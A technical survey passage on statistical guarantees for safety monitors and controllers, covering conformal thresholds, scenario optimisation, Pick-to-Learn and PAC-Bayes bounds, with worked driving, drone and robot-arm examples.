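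The second half depends on which PAC analysis one uses. Luo and colleagues take a fixed threshold and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which does require at least ln(1/β)/(2ε²) cases. They describe this inequality as the tightest possible up to constants, which is true when the error rate could be anything but not when it is near zero. If a fixed threshold misses none of the test cases, the exact binomial bound needs only about ln(1/β)/ε of them. The table compares the smallest sample each method can use, with 95% confidence for the two calibration-conditional methods and no missed alarms in the tests.

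| Limit on the missed-alarm rate | Conformal (marginal guarantee) | Binomial bound | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

So a binomial bound for one fixed threshold also achieves the 1/ε rate. A threshold fixed in advance may be a poor one, but the team can tune a single threshold on the same data without needing more of it. If the team sets the threshold at the largest of its n unsafe scores, the miss rate exceeds ε only if all n scores fell among the lowest 1−ε of the distribution, which has probability at most (1−ε)^n. The same formula applies to n tests of a fixed threshold with no misses, so the team can use the same 59 collisions both to set the threshold and to certify a 5% limit. Vovk's 2012 paper already contained a general inequality for conformal thresholds that gives the 1/ε rate.

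The remaining advantage is a factor of about ln(1/β), or 3 at 95% confidence and 7 at 99.9%. It comes from a weaker guarantee, which bounds only the average miss rate over calibration sets. Luo and colleagues' opening example is a 5% miss rate from 30 dangerous cases. With 30 cases, the procedure sets the threshold at the largest score, and the miss rate averages 1/31, or 3.2%. Yet about 21% of such calibration sets leave a true miss rate above 5%. With 19 cases, the minimum for this target, the share rises to 38%.

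Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees differ and argue that the marginal one suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. The operator of a large fleet has more reason to worry, because every car uses the same threshold and an unlucky calibration set affects all of them at once. Luo and colleagues also see it as an advantage that the marginal guarantee "always holds", whereas a PAC guarantee can fail with probability β. However, the marginal guarantee averages over all calibration sets, including the unlucky ones. Averaging a calibration-conditional limit of ε in the same way gives a marginal limit of ε+β.

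Conformal prediction does have a real advantage when the calibration cases are exchangeable but not independent, since the binomial calculation no longer applies.

### When some misses are worse than others

The procedure so far counts a scraped bumper and a fatal crash as one missed alarm each. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the procedure to any loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. In the driving example, the loss could be the severity of the crash, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the alarm sounds at distance λ. A larger λ means an earlier alarm and a milder crash.

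Write L_i(λ) for the loss in calibration case i. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The B stands in for the unknown loss in the next case, which can't be worse than that. The expected loss in the next case is then at most α. To prove it, imagine that the team could see the next case too, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n+1 cases is at most α. Since the rule assumes the worst about the next case, its λ is at least λ′, and the loss at λ is no higher than at λ′. The value of λ′ doesn't depend on the order of the cases, and exchangeability makes the next case equally likely to be any of the n+1. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average, which is at most α. (The proof assumes that the most cautious setting always brings the loss down to α or less.)

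With n = 999, B = 1 and α = 0.01, the calibration losses can total at most 9. If every miss has a loss of 1, nine misses are allowed and the threshold is again the 990th smallest score. If the missed crashes have an average severity of 0.3, 30 misses are allowed. A higher maximum loss B requires more calibration cases, at least B/α − 1. If the worst crash has a loss of 100 instead of 1, the minimum rises from 99 cases to 9,999.

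Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the software failed to mark. They used 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The condition that caution never increases the loss is a serious restriction for safety filters, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This is of little use if the most cautious setting is harmful. If a car that brakes at everything has an average loss of 0.05, no setting can then meet a target of 0.01.

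Several papers from 2026 address this problem. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts: a loss that never rises with caution makes the choice of setting stable, and stability is enough to control the risk. A team could therefore try to establish stability another way. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the remedy above with one that adjusts the average loss curve instead of each case's loss. The second remedy gives a lower curve but compares it directly with α, without the finite-sample correction. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the setting governs how a policy chooses its actions, and the expected loss need not fall steadily as the setting changes.

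### Safety margins for robots

Engineers also use conformal thresholds as safety margins in planning. In an example from Lindemann and colleagues' survey, a robot has to pass within 0.6 units of two locations, with 95% probability, but knows where they are only from noisy sensors. The nonconformity score is the larger of the two sensor errors. Calibration gives a bound C, and both errors in a new pair of readings will stay within C 95% of the time. The planner then aims to pass within 0.6 − C of the measured locations. In 500 repetitions with fresh data, the sensor errors stayed within C for 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the time with calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000, respectively.

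The survey uses marginal guarantees throughout, though it notes that all its algorithms can be adapted to give calibration-conditional ones. Readers of this literature should therefore check which kind of guarantee "95% safe" refers to.

Conformal methods with more elaborate prediction sets often need one data set to work out the shape of the set and another to calibrate its size. In *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025) do both in a single optimisation on one data set. Their prediction sets are zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat sides, which can represent how a car's errors in two directions tend to occur together. They report smaller sets than standard conformal methods at similar coverage, and derive their guarantee from scenario optimisation.

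### What the adversary must not change

The marginal guarantee requires unsafe cases in deployment to be exchangeable with those in calibration. If another driver or an attacker helps cause these cases, that person's behaviour must be exchangeable too. A fixed distribution of road users or a fixed opponent meets this condition, as long as the calibration data come from the same source.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary changes how often danger arises, because Luo and colleagues set their threshold using only the unsafe cases. If reckless drivers cut in twice as often, the number of missed alarms doubles, but the monitor still misses about 1% of the unsafe situations.

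The guarantee fails when an attacker changes what the unsafe situations look like, for instance by recreating one of the nine calibration collisions that scored above the threshold. The attacker can also interfere during calibration by causing many collisions that the monitor easily predicts, which fills the calibration set with small predicted distances. This lowers the threshold, so the alarm sounds too late for other kinds of collision.

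Exchangeability can fail even when nobody is attacking the system. Drivers who trust the alarm may pay less attention to the road and get into situations that were rare when the team collected its data. Luo and colleagues leave this feedback effect to future work. They suggest collecting a new calibration set when conditions change, which is practical if about 50 unsafe cases are enough. This works if conditions change once and then stay stable, but an attacker who watches the new threshold can change tactics again, and the team learns of the change only from further unsafe cases. Other variants of conformal prediction tolerate limited tampering with each case, or adjust the threshold as errors occur, but they give different guarantees.

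## Designing a component against sampled cases with scenario optimisation

A conformal threshold is a single number, but most safety components have many adjustable numbers. Scenario optimisation sets all of them at once and uses the same sample to bound the design's failure rate, so the team doesn't have to hold back test data. Calafiore and Campi (2004) started this line of work in *Uncertain convex programs*, which considers design problems whose constraints depend on an uncertain parameter.

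### Replacing a probability with a sample

The designer wants the cheapest design x that avoids failure with probability at least 1−ε:

$$\min_x\; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{\delta}\big(f(x,\delta) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Here δ stands for everything uncertain about a case, such as a gust of wind or another driver's move, and f is positive when the design fails. This problem is usually intractable, even for someone who knows the distribution of δ. The designer therefore draws N independent cases, called scenarios, and solves an ordinary optimisation problem instead:

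$$\min_x\; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x,\delta_i) \le 0 \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,N.$$

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build a safety monitor. The monitor is a function h that is positive at the states it declares safe and zero or negative outside the permitted region. It is a weighted sum of fixed terms, and the weights are the design variables. For each sampled disturbance and every state in the permitted region, the program requires h after one step to be at least a fixed fraction of its current value. Subject to these constraints, it makes h as large as possible so that the monitor declares many states safe. A disturbance that meets the condition can't carry the system from a state declared safe out of the permitted region in one step.

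The team can't apply the binomial bound to these N disturbances, because the optimiser chose the weights to suit them. Wu and colleagues point out that several earlier papers on data-driven certificates chose a function from the data and then applied an inequality that holds for a fixed function, a step that needs further justification.

### Why the number of design variables matters

A support constraint is a scenario whose removal would change the optimal design. Most scenarios are not support constraints, because the design satisfies them with room to spare.

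Suppose the problem has a single best solution and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and has an objective value no higher than the same weighted average of theirs. With d design variables, the problem then has at most d support constraints. With two variables, for example, the best design typically sits in a corner where two constraints meet, and removing the others would not move it.

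Having at most d support constraints limits the average failure rate. Suppose we add one new scenario to the N and solve the enlarged program. If the new scenario violates the old design, removing it from the enlarged program changes the solution, so it must be a support constraint. At most d of the N+1 scenarios are support constraints, and the new one is equally likely to be any of the N+1, so it violates the old design with probability at most d/(N+1).

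For a limit that holds with confidence 1−β for the sample actually drawn, the condition is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, showed that the left-hand side is the exact probability of a false certificate when the program always has d support constraints. They call such programs fully supported. The result follows from a counting argument. Pick any d of the N scenarios and let v be the violation probability of the design they produce on their own. These d are the support constraints of the whole program exactly when the other N−d scenarios all satisfy that design, which has probability (1−v)^(N−d). Only one group of d can be the support set, so the probabilities for all the groups add up to one:

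$$\binom{N}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-v)^{N-d}\big] = 1.$$

This equation holds for every N ≥ d, and the only distribution of v that satisfies it for all such N is Pr(v ≤ t) = t^d. Multiplying the density of this distribution by the probability that the group is the support set, then summing over all groups and integrating over v above ε, gives the binomial sum. Convex programs with fewer support constraints fail less often, so the same formula is an upper bound for them.

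With d = 1, the sum reduces to (1−ε)^N, the formula for N tests without a failure.

### A worked example with ten variables

Suppose the monitor has ten weights and the team wants a risk level of 1% with β equal to one in a million. The smallest N that brings the sum down to β is 3,260. Certifying a finished component at the same levels takes 1,375 tests without a failure, so choosing all ten weights from the same data takes about 2.4 times as many cases.

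Splitting the data would give a looser limit on the violation probability here if the program is fully supported. A team with 3,260 scenarios might design on 1,885 of them and test on the other 1,375. The design would have an average violation probability of 10/1,886, or 0.53%, so about seven tests would be expected to fail. The binomial bound would then give a limit of 2.1%, about twice the limit from using all the data for both purposes.

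A simpler formula, which needs no computer, requires N to be at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d). *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a classical bound based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the available designs can divide into satisfied and violated in every possible way. In the example, the simple formula gives 4,764 scenarios and the VC bound gives 49,072 for a VC dimension of ten, but that bound doesn't require convexity.

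The 1% limit applies to each disturbance, not to a whole drive. To get a 1% limit over 100 steps, the team needs a limit of about 0.0001 per step, which takes roughly 325,000 scenarios. Larger designs also need many more scenarios. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but even if it were, a component with a million weights would need about 100 million scenarios for a 1% limit.

### Discarding a few scenarios

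A single freak gust in the sample can force a very cautious design. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, let the designer drop k of the N scenarios after seeing them and optimise against the rest. The condition becomes

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The result holds whatever rule the designer uses to choose the k scenarios, including the one that lowers the objective value most. With ten variables and k = 10, the factor in front of the sum is 92,378, and the number of scenarios required rises from 3,260 to 6,555.

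*On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2023) points out that this bound isn't tight and studies a stricter removal rule. The designer solves the program, removes its support constraints, solves again, and repeats. For fully supported programs that discard d scenarios at a time, the factor in front of the sum disappears (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025, *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*). In the example, one round removes ten scenarios, and 4,868 scenarios are enough.

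Both bounds require the team to fix k before it sees the data. If the team instead computes a design for every k from 0 to 10 and keeps the one it likes best, it must make all eleven certificates hold at once, for instance by giving each an eleventh of β. This raises the number of scenarios required by the original discarding bound from 6,555 to about 6,900. The team has no valid certificate if it keeps discarding scenarios until the objective value looks acceptable and then puts the final k into the formula.

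### Counting the scenarios that determined the design

If the problem is not convex, the number of support constraints can exceed the number of design variables, and the team may not know a useful limit in advance. The team can still solve the problem first and then count s, the number of scenarios in a subset that produces the same design by itself. Such a subset is called a compressed set.

The selection of this subset has to be consistent. If the procedure picks a subset T from the full data, it must also pick T from any smaller data set that contains T. Researchers call this property preference, or stability. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, study the sharpest known bound for such procedures. The limit ε solves

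$$\frac{\binom{N}{s}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-s}}{\sum_{m=s}^{N-1}\binom{m}{s}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-s}} = \frac{\beta}{N}.$$

With 3,260 scenarios and β at one in a million, the limit is 0.76% for a compressed set of 3, 1.19% for a set of 10, and 5.1% for a set of 100. The convex bound gave 1% for ten variables, so the limit is 0.19 percentage points higher when s turns out to be ten, but the team doesn't have to know s beforehand. If only three scenarios mattered, the team gets a lower limit than the convex bound gave.

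Paccagnan and Tirlea's proof shows where the β/N comes from. Consider the event that the first m scenarios compress to a particular s of them and that the resulting design fails more often than the limit allows. This remains true after one more scenario only if the new scenario leaves the bad design unchanged, which has probability at most 1−ε. The event therefore becomes less likely with each added scenario. For any given m, the probabilities of such events also sum to at most one, because the data compress to only one subset. The proof combines these two facts over sample sizes from 0 to N−1, and each size contributes at most β/N to the chance of a false certificate. Paccagnan and Tirlea also construct an example, using random numbers between 0 and 1, in which that chance comes arbitrarily close to β, so improving the bound requires assuming more than preference.

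Campi and Garatti's *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) derives both a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a new case changes the compressed set. *Learning by Compression* (2026) gives a simpler form of the upper limit, the ratio s/N plus a margin. In the last example above, the ratio is 100/3,260, or 3.1%, and the exact upper limit is 5.1%, a margin of two percentage points.

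A large compressed set doesn't prove that a design is unreliable. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, describe a procedure that must choose a whole number when each scenario forbids one number. It chooses the sum of the forbidden numbers plus one. Nearly every scenario affects the answer, so no small subset can reproduce it, yet the VC bound shows that the procedure becomes reliable with enough data. The paper also constructs a two-variable convex program for which the VC dimension is infinite but the convex scenario bound still holds. Each theory gives a condition that is sufficient for reliability but not necessary.

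Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek (2023), in *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization*, compared scenario bounds with bounds from learning theory by training support vector machines in randomised experiments on 13 real problems. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin, and a subset of the training examples, the support vectors, is enough to reproduce that boundary. The scenario bounds were often tighter when a classifier could fit all the training data, particularly when the true error was small. They also always ruled out some error rates, whereas a vacuous bound allows any error from 0% to 100%. Because training a support vector machine is a convex problem, the results give little indication of how tight such bounds are for neural networks.

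### Certifying a neural network on its training data

Ordinary training of a neural network uses every example and leaves no small subset that would reproduce the result. According to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), no compression scheme for deep networks existed until recently. The method that changed this is Pick-to-Learn, which wraps a loop around any training algorithm. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe the loop as follows:

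1. Start with an initial design and an empty training set T.
2. Check the current design against every data point outside T.
3. If they all pass, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the point with the worst failure to T, retrain on T, and return to step 2.

The loop has the preference property, so the team can use the final size of T as s in the bound above. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. For classifiers, *Sample Compression Unleashed* describes a version that stops once the network gives the correct label a probability above one half on every example outside T.

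Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled rollouts for training a monitor, and the loop stops with 50 of them in T. At β = 0.001, the limit on the monitor's failure rate is about 0.85%. The network has learned only from those 50 rollouts and whatever went into the initial design, since the other 9,950 were used only to check it. If some labels are wrong, the loop may have to add those rollouts to T until the network has memorised them, which raises the limit.

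The holdout method is still competitive. If the team had trained on 8,000 rollouts and kept 2,000 for testing, it would have obtained a limit at least as low, provided no more than five test rollouts failed. Pick-to-Learn is more attractive when the team has so little data that holding out a fifth of it would noticeably harm the monitor.

Paccagnan and colleagues tested the method on a standard problem, which is to draw a small region that will contain a simulated oscillator's state at time 100 when its starting state is uncertain. Their training algorithm fits a polynomial to the points in T and draws the region just large enough to hold them. The loop then adds to T the point furthest outside the region, as measured by the polynomial. They report better designs and certificates than methods that set data aside for conformal calibration or testing. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using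 Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) adapts the loop to active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the data points. It replaces the exact ranking of the points with an approximate one calibrated by conformal prediction.

### Solving a scenario program at every step

So far the team has solved its scenario program once, before deployment. Scenario-based predictive control solves a new one at every time step, and it comes closest to a run-time safety filter of the uses of scenario optimisation described here. In *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013), the controller measures the current state and samples K sequences of future disturbances. It then finds the plan that minimises an objective while keeping all K predicted trajectories within the limits, applies only the first action, and repeats the process at the next step.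 If the objective is the distance from the action that an ordinary controller proposes, the same program works as a filter that makes the smallest correction needed to keep those trajectories within the limits.

A five-step plan with two inputs per step has ten variables, so the standard theory allows for up to ten support constraints. Schildbach and colleagues observe that only the first action takes effect, and that the limits on the next state depend only on that action. Because that action has two inputs, there are at most two support constraints, however far ahead the controller plans. With K scenarios, the average violation probability at the next step is then at most 2/(K+1), so 19 scenarios are enough to keep it within 10%.

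In a 10,000-step simulation of this example, the state left the permitted region in 9.87% of steps. Earlier methods needed about 400 scenarios and produced violations in about 0.05% of steps, far more cautious than the 10% limit requires. With a 20-step plan, they needed about 900 scenarios.

Schildbach and colleagues also tried discarding scenarios. When the controller used 1,295 scenarios and dropped 100 of them, the average cost fell only from 3.78 to 3.72, but its standard deviation fell from 0.54 to 0.42 because a single extreme scenario could no longer determine the controller's action.

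This guarantee suits systems in which occasional violations do little harm. Schildbach and colleagues mention building temperature and wind turbine blade stress. The guarantee limits the average share of steps with a violation. With a limit of 0.1%, a car with two inputs would need 1,999 scenarios at every step and could still have one violation, on average, in a drive of 1,000 steps.

A second weakness is that the method doesn't provide the fallback that a safety filter's induction argument relies on, which must work from every state the filter allows. Schildbach and colleagues assume that the program has a solution at every step. They consider this reasonable for buildings, and where it isn't reasonable they suggest soft constraints, which the controller may break for a penalty. Soft constraints aren't enough for a car that finds no acceptable plan at 30 metres per second, so a filter of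 this kind would still need a separately verified fallback. More recently, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses scenarios to make a predictive controller more robust.

### What the bound assumes about an opponent

All these bounds require the scenarios and the future cases to be i.i.d. draws from one distribution. The team doesn't need to know the distribution's form, as long as it can draw enough samples from it. Schildbach and colleagues place no restriction on the distribution's shape or on the range of possible disturbances, but they assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, which a gust lasting several seconds would violate.

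An opponent fits this assumption if its behaviour in each case is a fresh draw from the sampled distribution. It may even react to the component. For example, each scenario can be a complete rule for how another driver responds to what the car does, and the constraint can require the design to cope with that rule. However, the draw of the rule must not depend on the finished design.

An attacker who studies the finished design and then chooses a disturbance breaks the assumption. Optimisation makes the attack easier, because minimising the objective pushes the design up against its support constraints. A disturbance slightly worse than one of the scenarios behind those constraints may cause a failure. If the designer discarded scenarios, the attacker may not need to search, since the final design can fail in those cases.

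Each constraint in Wu and colleagues' monitor covers every state in the permitted region. An attacker who can choose only the starting state, from among those the monitor classifies as safe, therefore can't raise the failure rate above the certified limit, but one who can choose the disturbance could raise it. To cover bounded changes to the disturbance, the designer would have to make each sampled constraint hold for the worst allowed change.

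## Certifying a trained policy on its training data with PAC-Bayes bounds

A scenario bound stays low only if the design has few parameters or was determined by a small part of the data. A neural network trained in the ordinary way meets neither condition. PAC-Bayes bounds instead depend on how far training moved the network from a starting point that the team chose before seeing the data. David McAllester published the first PAC-Bayes theorems in the late 1990s, and roboticists later applied them to control policies.

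### Distributions over policies

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. For a neural network, this distribution usually has a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and drawing a policy means drawing every weight at random.

Before seeing any data, the team fixes one such distribution, the prior Q₀. It then collects N i.i.d. situations and trains on them to get a second distribution, the posterior Q. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q doesn't have to follow from Q₀ by Bayes' rule. A poor prior makes the resulting limit high, but the limit is still valid.

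The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{Q_0(w)}\right].$$

The divergence of the posterior from the prior is zero if training changed nothing and infinite if the posterior gives some probability to policies that the prior ruled out. If the prior treats 1,000 monitors as equally likely and training picks one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the weights are drawn from normal distributions and training changes only their means, moving one mean by one standard deviation adds ½ to the divergence, and moving it by two adds 2.

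### The bound and its proof

For a policy w, let R(w) be its violation probability and R̂(w) the fraction of the N training situations in which it fails. R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the averages of these numbers over policies drawn from Q. The bound compares the two averages by means of the KL divergence between two biased coins, which has a lower-case symbol:

$$\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

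With confidence 1−β, every posterior Q satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\beta)}{N}.$$

Substituting the observed R̂(Q) and raising R(Q) until the two sides are equal gives an upper limit on R(Q). Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) note in *PAC-Bayes Control* that this version, due to Maurer, improves slightly on McAllester's original.

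The proof starts with one fixed policy whose violation probability is p. The chance that it fails in exactly k of N situations is $\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$. Multiplying this by $e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}(k/N\|p)}$ cancels every p and leaves $\binom{N}{k}(k/N)^k(1-k/N)^{N-k}$. This is the chance of k heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability k/N, so it is at most 1. Since k can take N+1 values, the average of $e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}}$ over data sets is at most N+1. Maurer's finer calculation lowers this bound to 2√N when N is at least 8.

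Now draw the policy from the prior. The prior doesn't depend on the data, so the average over both policies and data sets is still at most 2√N. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/β times its average with probability at most β. With confidence 1−β, the data set actually drawn therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_0}\Big[e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))}\Big] \le \frac{2\sqrt N}{\beta}.$$

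The next step, called a change of measure, moves from the prior to the posterior. For any function f,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{Q_0}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

This holds because the right side minus the left is the KL divergence between Q and the distribution proportional to Q₀eᶠ, and a KL divergence is never negative. Substituting N·kl(R̂(w)‖R(w)) for f and dividing by N bounds the average of kl(R̂(w)‖R(w)) over the posterior. Since kl is convex, its value at the averages R̂(Q) and R(Q) is no larger than this average, which completes the proof. The change of measure works for every Q, so the team can choose Q after seeing the data, and the only penalty for doing so is the KL term.

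### The driving agent again

Suppose the 10,000 rollouts were also used to train the driving agent, and policies drawn from the posterior fail in 0.03% of them on average. Suppose the KL divergence is 50, as it would be if training moved 100 weights by one prior standard deviation each. At β = 0.001, ln(2√N/β) is ln 200,000, or 12.2, so the right-hand side is 62.2/10,000, or 0.00622. Solving kl(0.0003‖ε) = 0.00622 gives a bound of ε ≈ 0.0075, compared with 0.0013 from three failures in 10,000 fresh tests.

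The limit depends heavily on how far training moved the weights:

| KL divergence | What would produce it | Limit on the average violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change from the prior | 0.0021 |
| 6.9 | Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely policies | 0.0029 |
| 50 | Moving 100 weights by one standard deviation | 0.0075 |
| 500 | Moving 1,000 weights by one standard deviation | 0.052 |
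| 5,000 | Moving a million weights by a tenth of a standard deviation | 0.40 |

The team accepts a higher limit so that it doesn't have to set any rollouts aside. At a KL divergence of 50, setting some aside would have been better. If the team had trained on 8,000 rollouts and tested on the other 2,000, the binomial bound would have been at most 0.0075 with four or fewer failures, and an agent that fails 0.03% of the time would fail fewer than one of those tests on average. At a divergence of 6.9, the PAC-Bayes limit is lower than the 0.0034 that the binomial bound would give if all 2,000 tests passed.

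The bound can also serve as the training objective. Since it covers all posteriors at once, the team can recompute it after every training step and keep the posterior with the lowest value, whereas choosing among components by their results on a test set would invalidate the binomial certificate. Majumdar and colleagues train on a simpler version,

$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\beta)}{2N}},$$

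in which the square root acts as a penalty for straying from the prior. In the driving example this version gives 0.056, more than seven times the limit from the kl version. They therefore minimise the simple version and then report the limit from the other.

To find R̂(Q), the team has to know how policies it didn't originally run would have performed in the same situations, so it needs a simulator or situations it can repeat. For a neural network, it also has to estimate the average from a finite number of policies drawn from Q and allow for the error in that estimate. With 30,000 draws and another 0.001 of error probability, the limit in the driving example rises from 0.0075 to 0.0091. Trying each of those policies in all 10,000 situations would take 300 million simulated rollouts.

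### Why large networks get useless bounds

The last row of the table shows the difficulty with large networks. Each weight moves only slightly, but a million small contributions to the divergence bring the limit to 40%. If each weight moved by half a standard deviation, the divergence would be 125,000 and the limit would be indistinguishable from 100%, which researchers call a vacuous bound. Larger standard deviations reduce the divergence, but they also add noise to the weights, so the policies drawn from the posterior perform worse. Language models have far more weights, so bounds for them rely on ways of shrinking the divergence term.

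The usual remedy is to learn the prior from data. The proof only requires the prior to be independent of the rollouts that appear in the bound, so a team can train the prior on some of its rollouts and use the rest to train and certify the posterior. The posterior can then stay closer to the prior.

Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, show how much the choice of prior can matter. They trained neural controllers with about 900 parameters to steer two simulated robots through a narrow passage. The cost ran from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With a prior chosen by hand, the bound was above 1 for every training set of up to 128 disturbance sequences. When they used part of the data to learn the prior, the bound fell below 1 with as few as four sequences. They also prove that, with suitable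 settings, splitting the data leaves the final posterior unchanged, so in theory the better bound doesn't reduce performance.

A learned prior gives up some of the method's original appeal, because the rollouts that trained it no longer count towards N. In the extreme case, the team trains only on the first part of the data and leaves the posterior equal to the prior. The KL term is then zero, and the method amounts to a holdout test on the remaining rollouts with a less efficient formula.

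### Robots in new environments

*PAC-Bayes Control* treats each environment as one data point. An environment is everything outside the robot that affects the outcome, such as obstacle positions, wind gusts or the object to pick up. Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using bounds that each hold with 99% confidence.

In the first example, a simulated ground robot drove at a fixed speed through 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, using a depth sensor to steer away from the nearest one. A rollout failed if the robot hit anything within five seconds. One version chose a distribution over 50 ready-made steering rules, so the KL divergence from the uniform prior was at most ln 50, or about 3.9. Another version adjusted ten weights freely.

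In the second task, a simulated arm had to lift objects drawn from a public collection of 3D models. A pretrained image network processed the camera's depth image, and training adjusted only the three layers after it. The prior favoured grasping each object near its centre.

The third task used a real 75-gram drone, which flew for five seconds among cylinders in a netted area. It had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked everything in the room and computed what a depth sensor would have measured. Training took place entirely in simulation.

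| Task | Training environments | Limit on the failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot, 50 rules | 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Ground robot, 50 rules | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Ground robot, 50 rules | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Ground robot, ten weights | 100 | 22.4% | 7.5% |
| Arm | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Drone | 1,000 | 11.4% | 2 of 20 flights |

The ground robot's rates, measured in 100,000 new environments, show that the limits were correct. Increasing the data from 100 to 10,000 environments mainly tightened the certificate, since the robot itself hardly improved.

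The arm has the highest limit, more than 11 percentage points above its measured failure rate. The researchers tested the arm on 1,000 new objects, and a binomial bound on those results would have been about 21%. Part of the gap comes from estimating the posterior's average by simulation, as described above. The researchers used 1,000 draws, and at a failure rate near 18% the allowance for sampling error alone adds about five percentage points. The KL penalty did seem to help the policy, since a network of the same design trained without it failed on about 22% of new objects.

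The drone flights are weak evidence. A drone that crashed on 20% of flights would still have about a one-in-five chance of crashing at most twice in 20 flights. The certificate covers the simulated environments, and the theory does not account for differences between the simulator and the real room.

All of these failure rates would be too high for a safety component, but they show that the bounds can be informative for neural policies with camera-like inputs. According to Majumdar and colleagues, there were no such guarantees for these policies before.

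### Certifying a failure predictor

Two of the same researchers later applied the theory to the monitor instead of the controller. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) leave an existing policy unchanged and train a separate network to predict its failures. For a drone, the network processes the four latest depth images 20 times a second. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so an alarm is useful only if it comes at least ten images before the collision.

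An error is either a failed rollout without a timely alarm or a successful rollout with an alarm. Each rollout counts as one data point, so the similarity between consecutive images doesn't matter. The team trained the prior on half of the environments and used the other half for the posterior and the bound. In the "hidden obstacles" setting, some obstacles were hidden from the drone behind others. The arm's task was to pick up mugs, using three policies of different quality.

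| Setting | Environments (prior + bound) | Policy's failure rate | Limit on wrong predictions | Measured in simulation | Measured on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 10,000 + 10,000 | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 10,000 + 10,000 | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 5,000 + 5,000 | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 5,000 + 5,000 | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
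| Arm, worst policy | 5,000 + 5,000 | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

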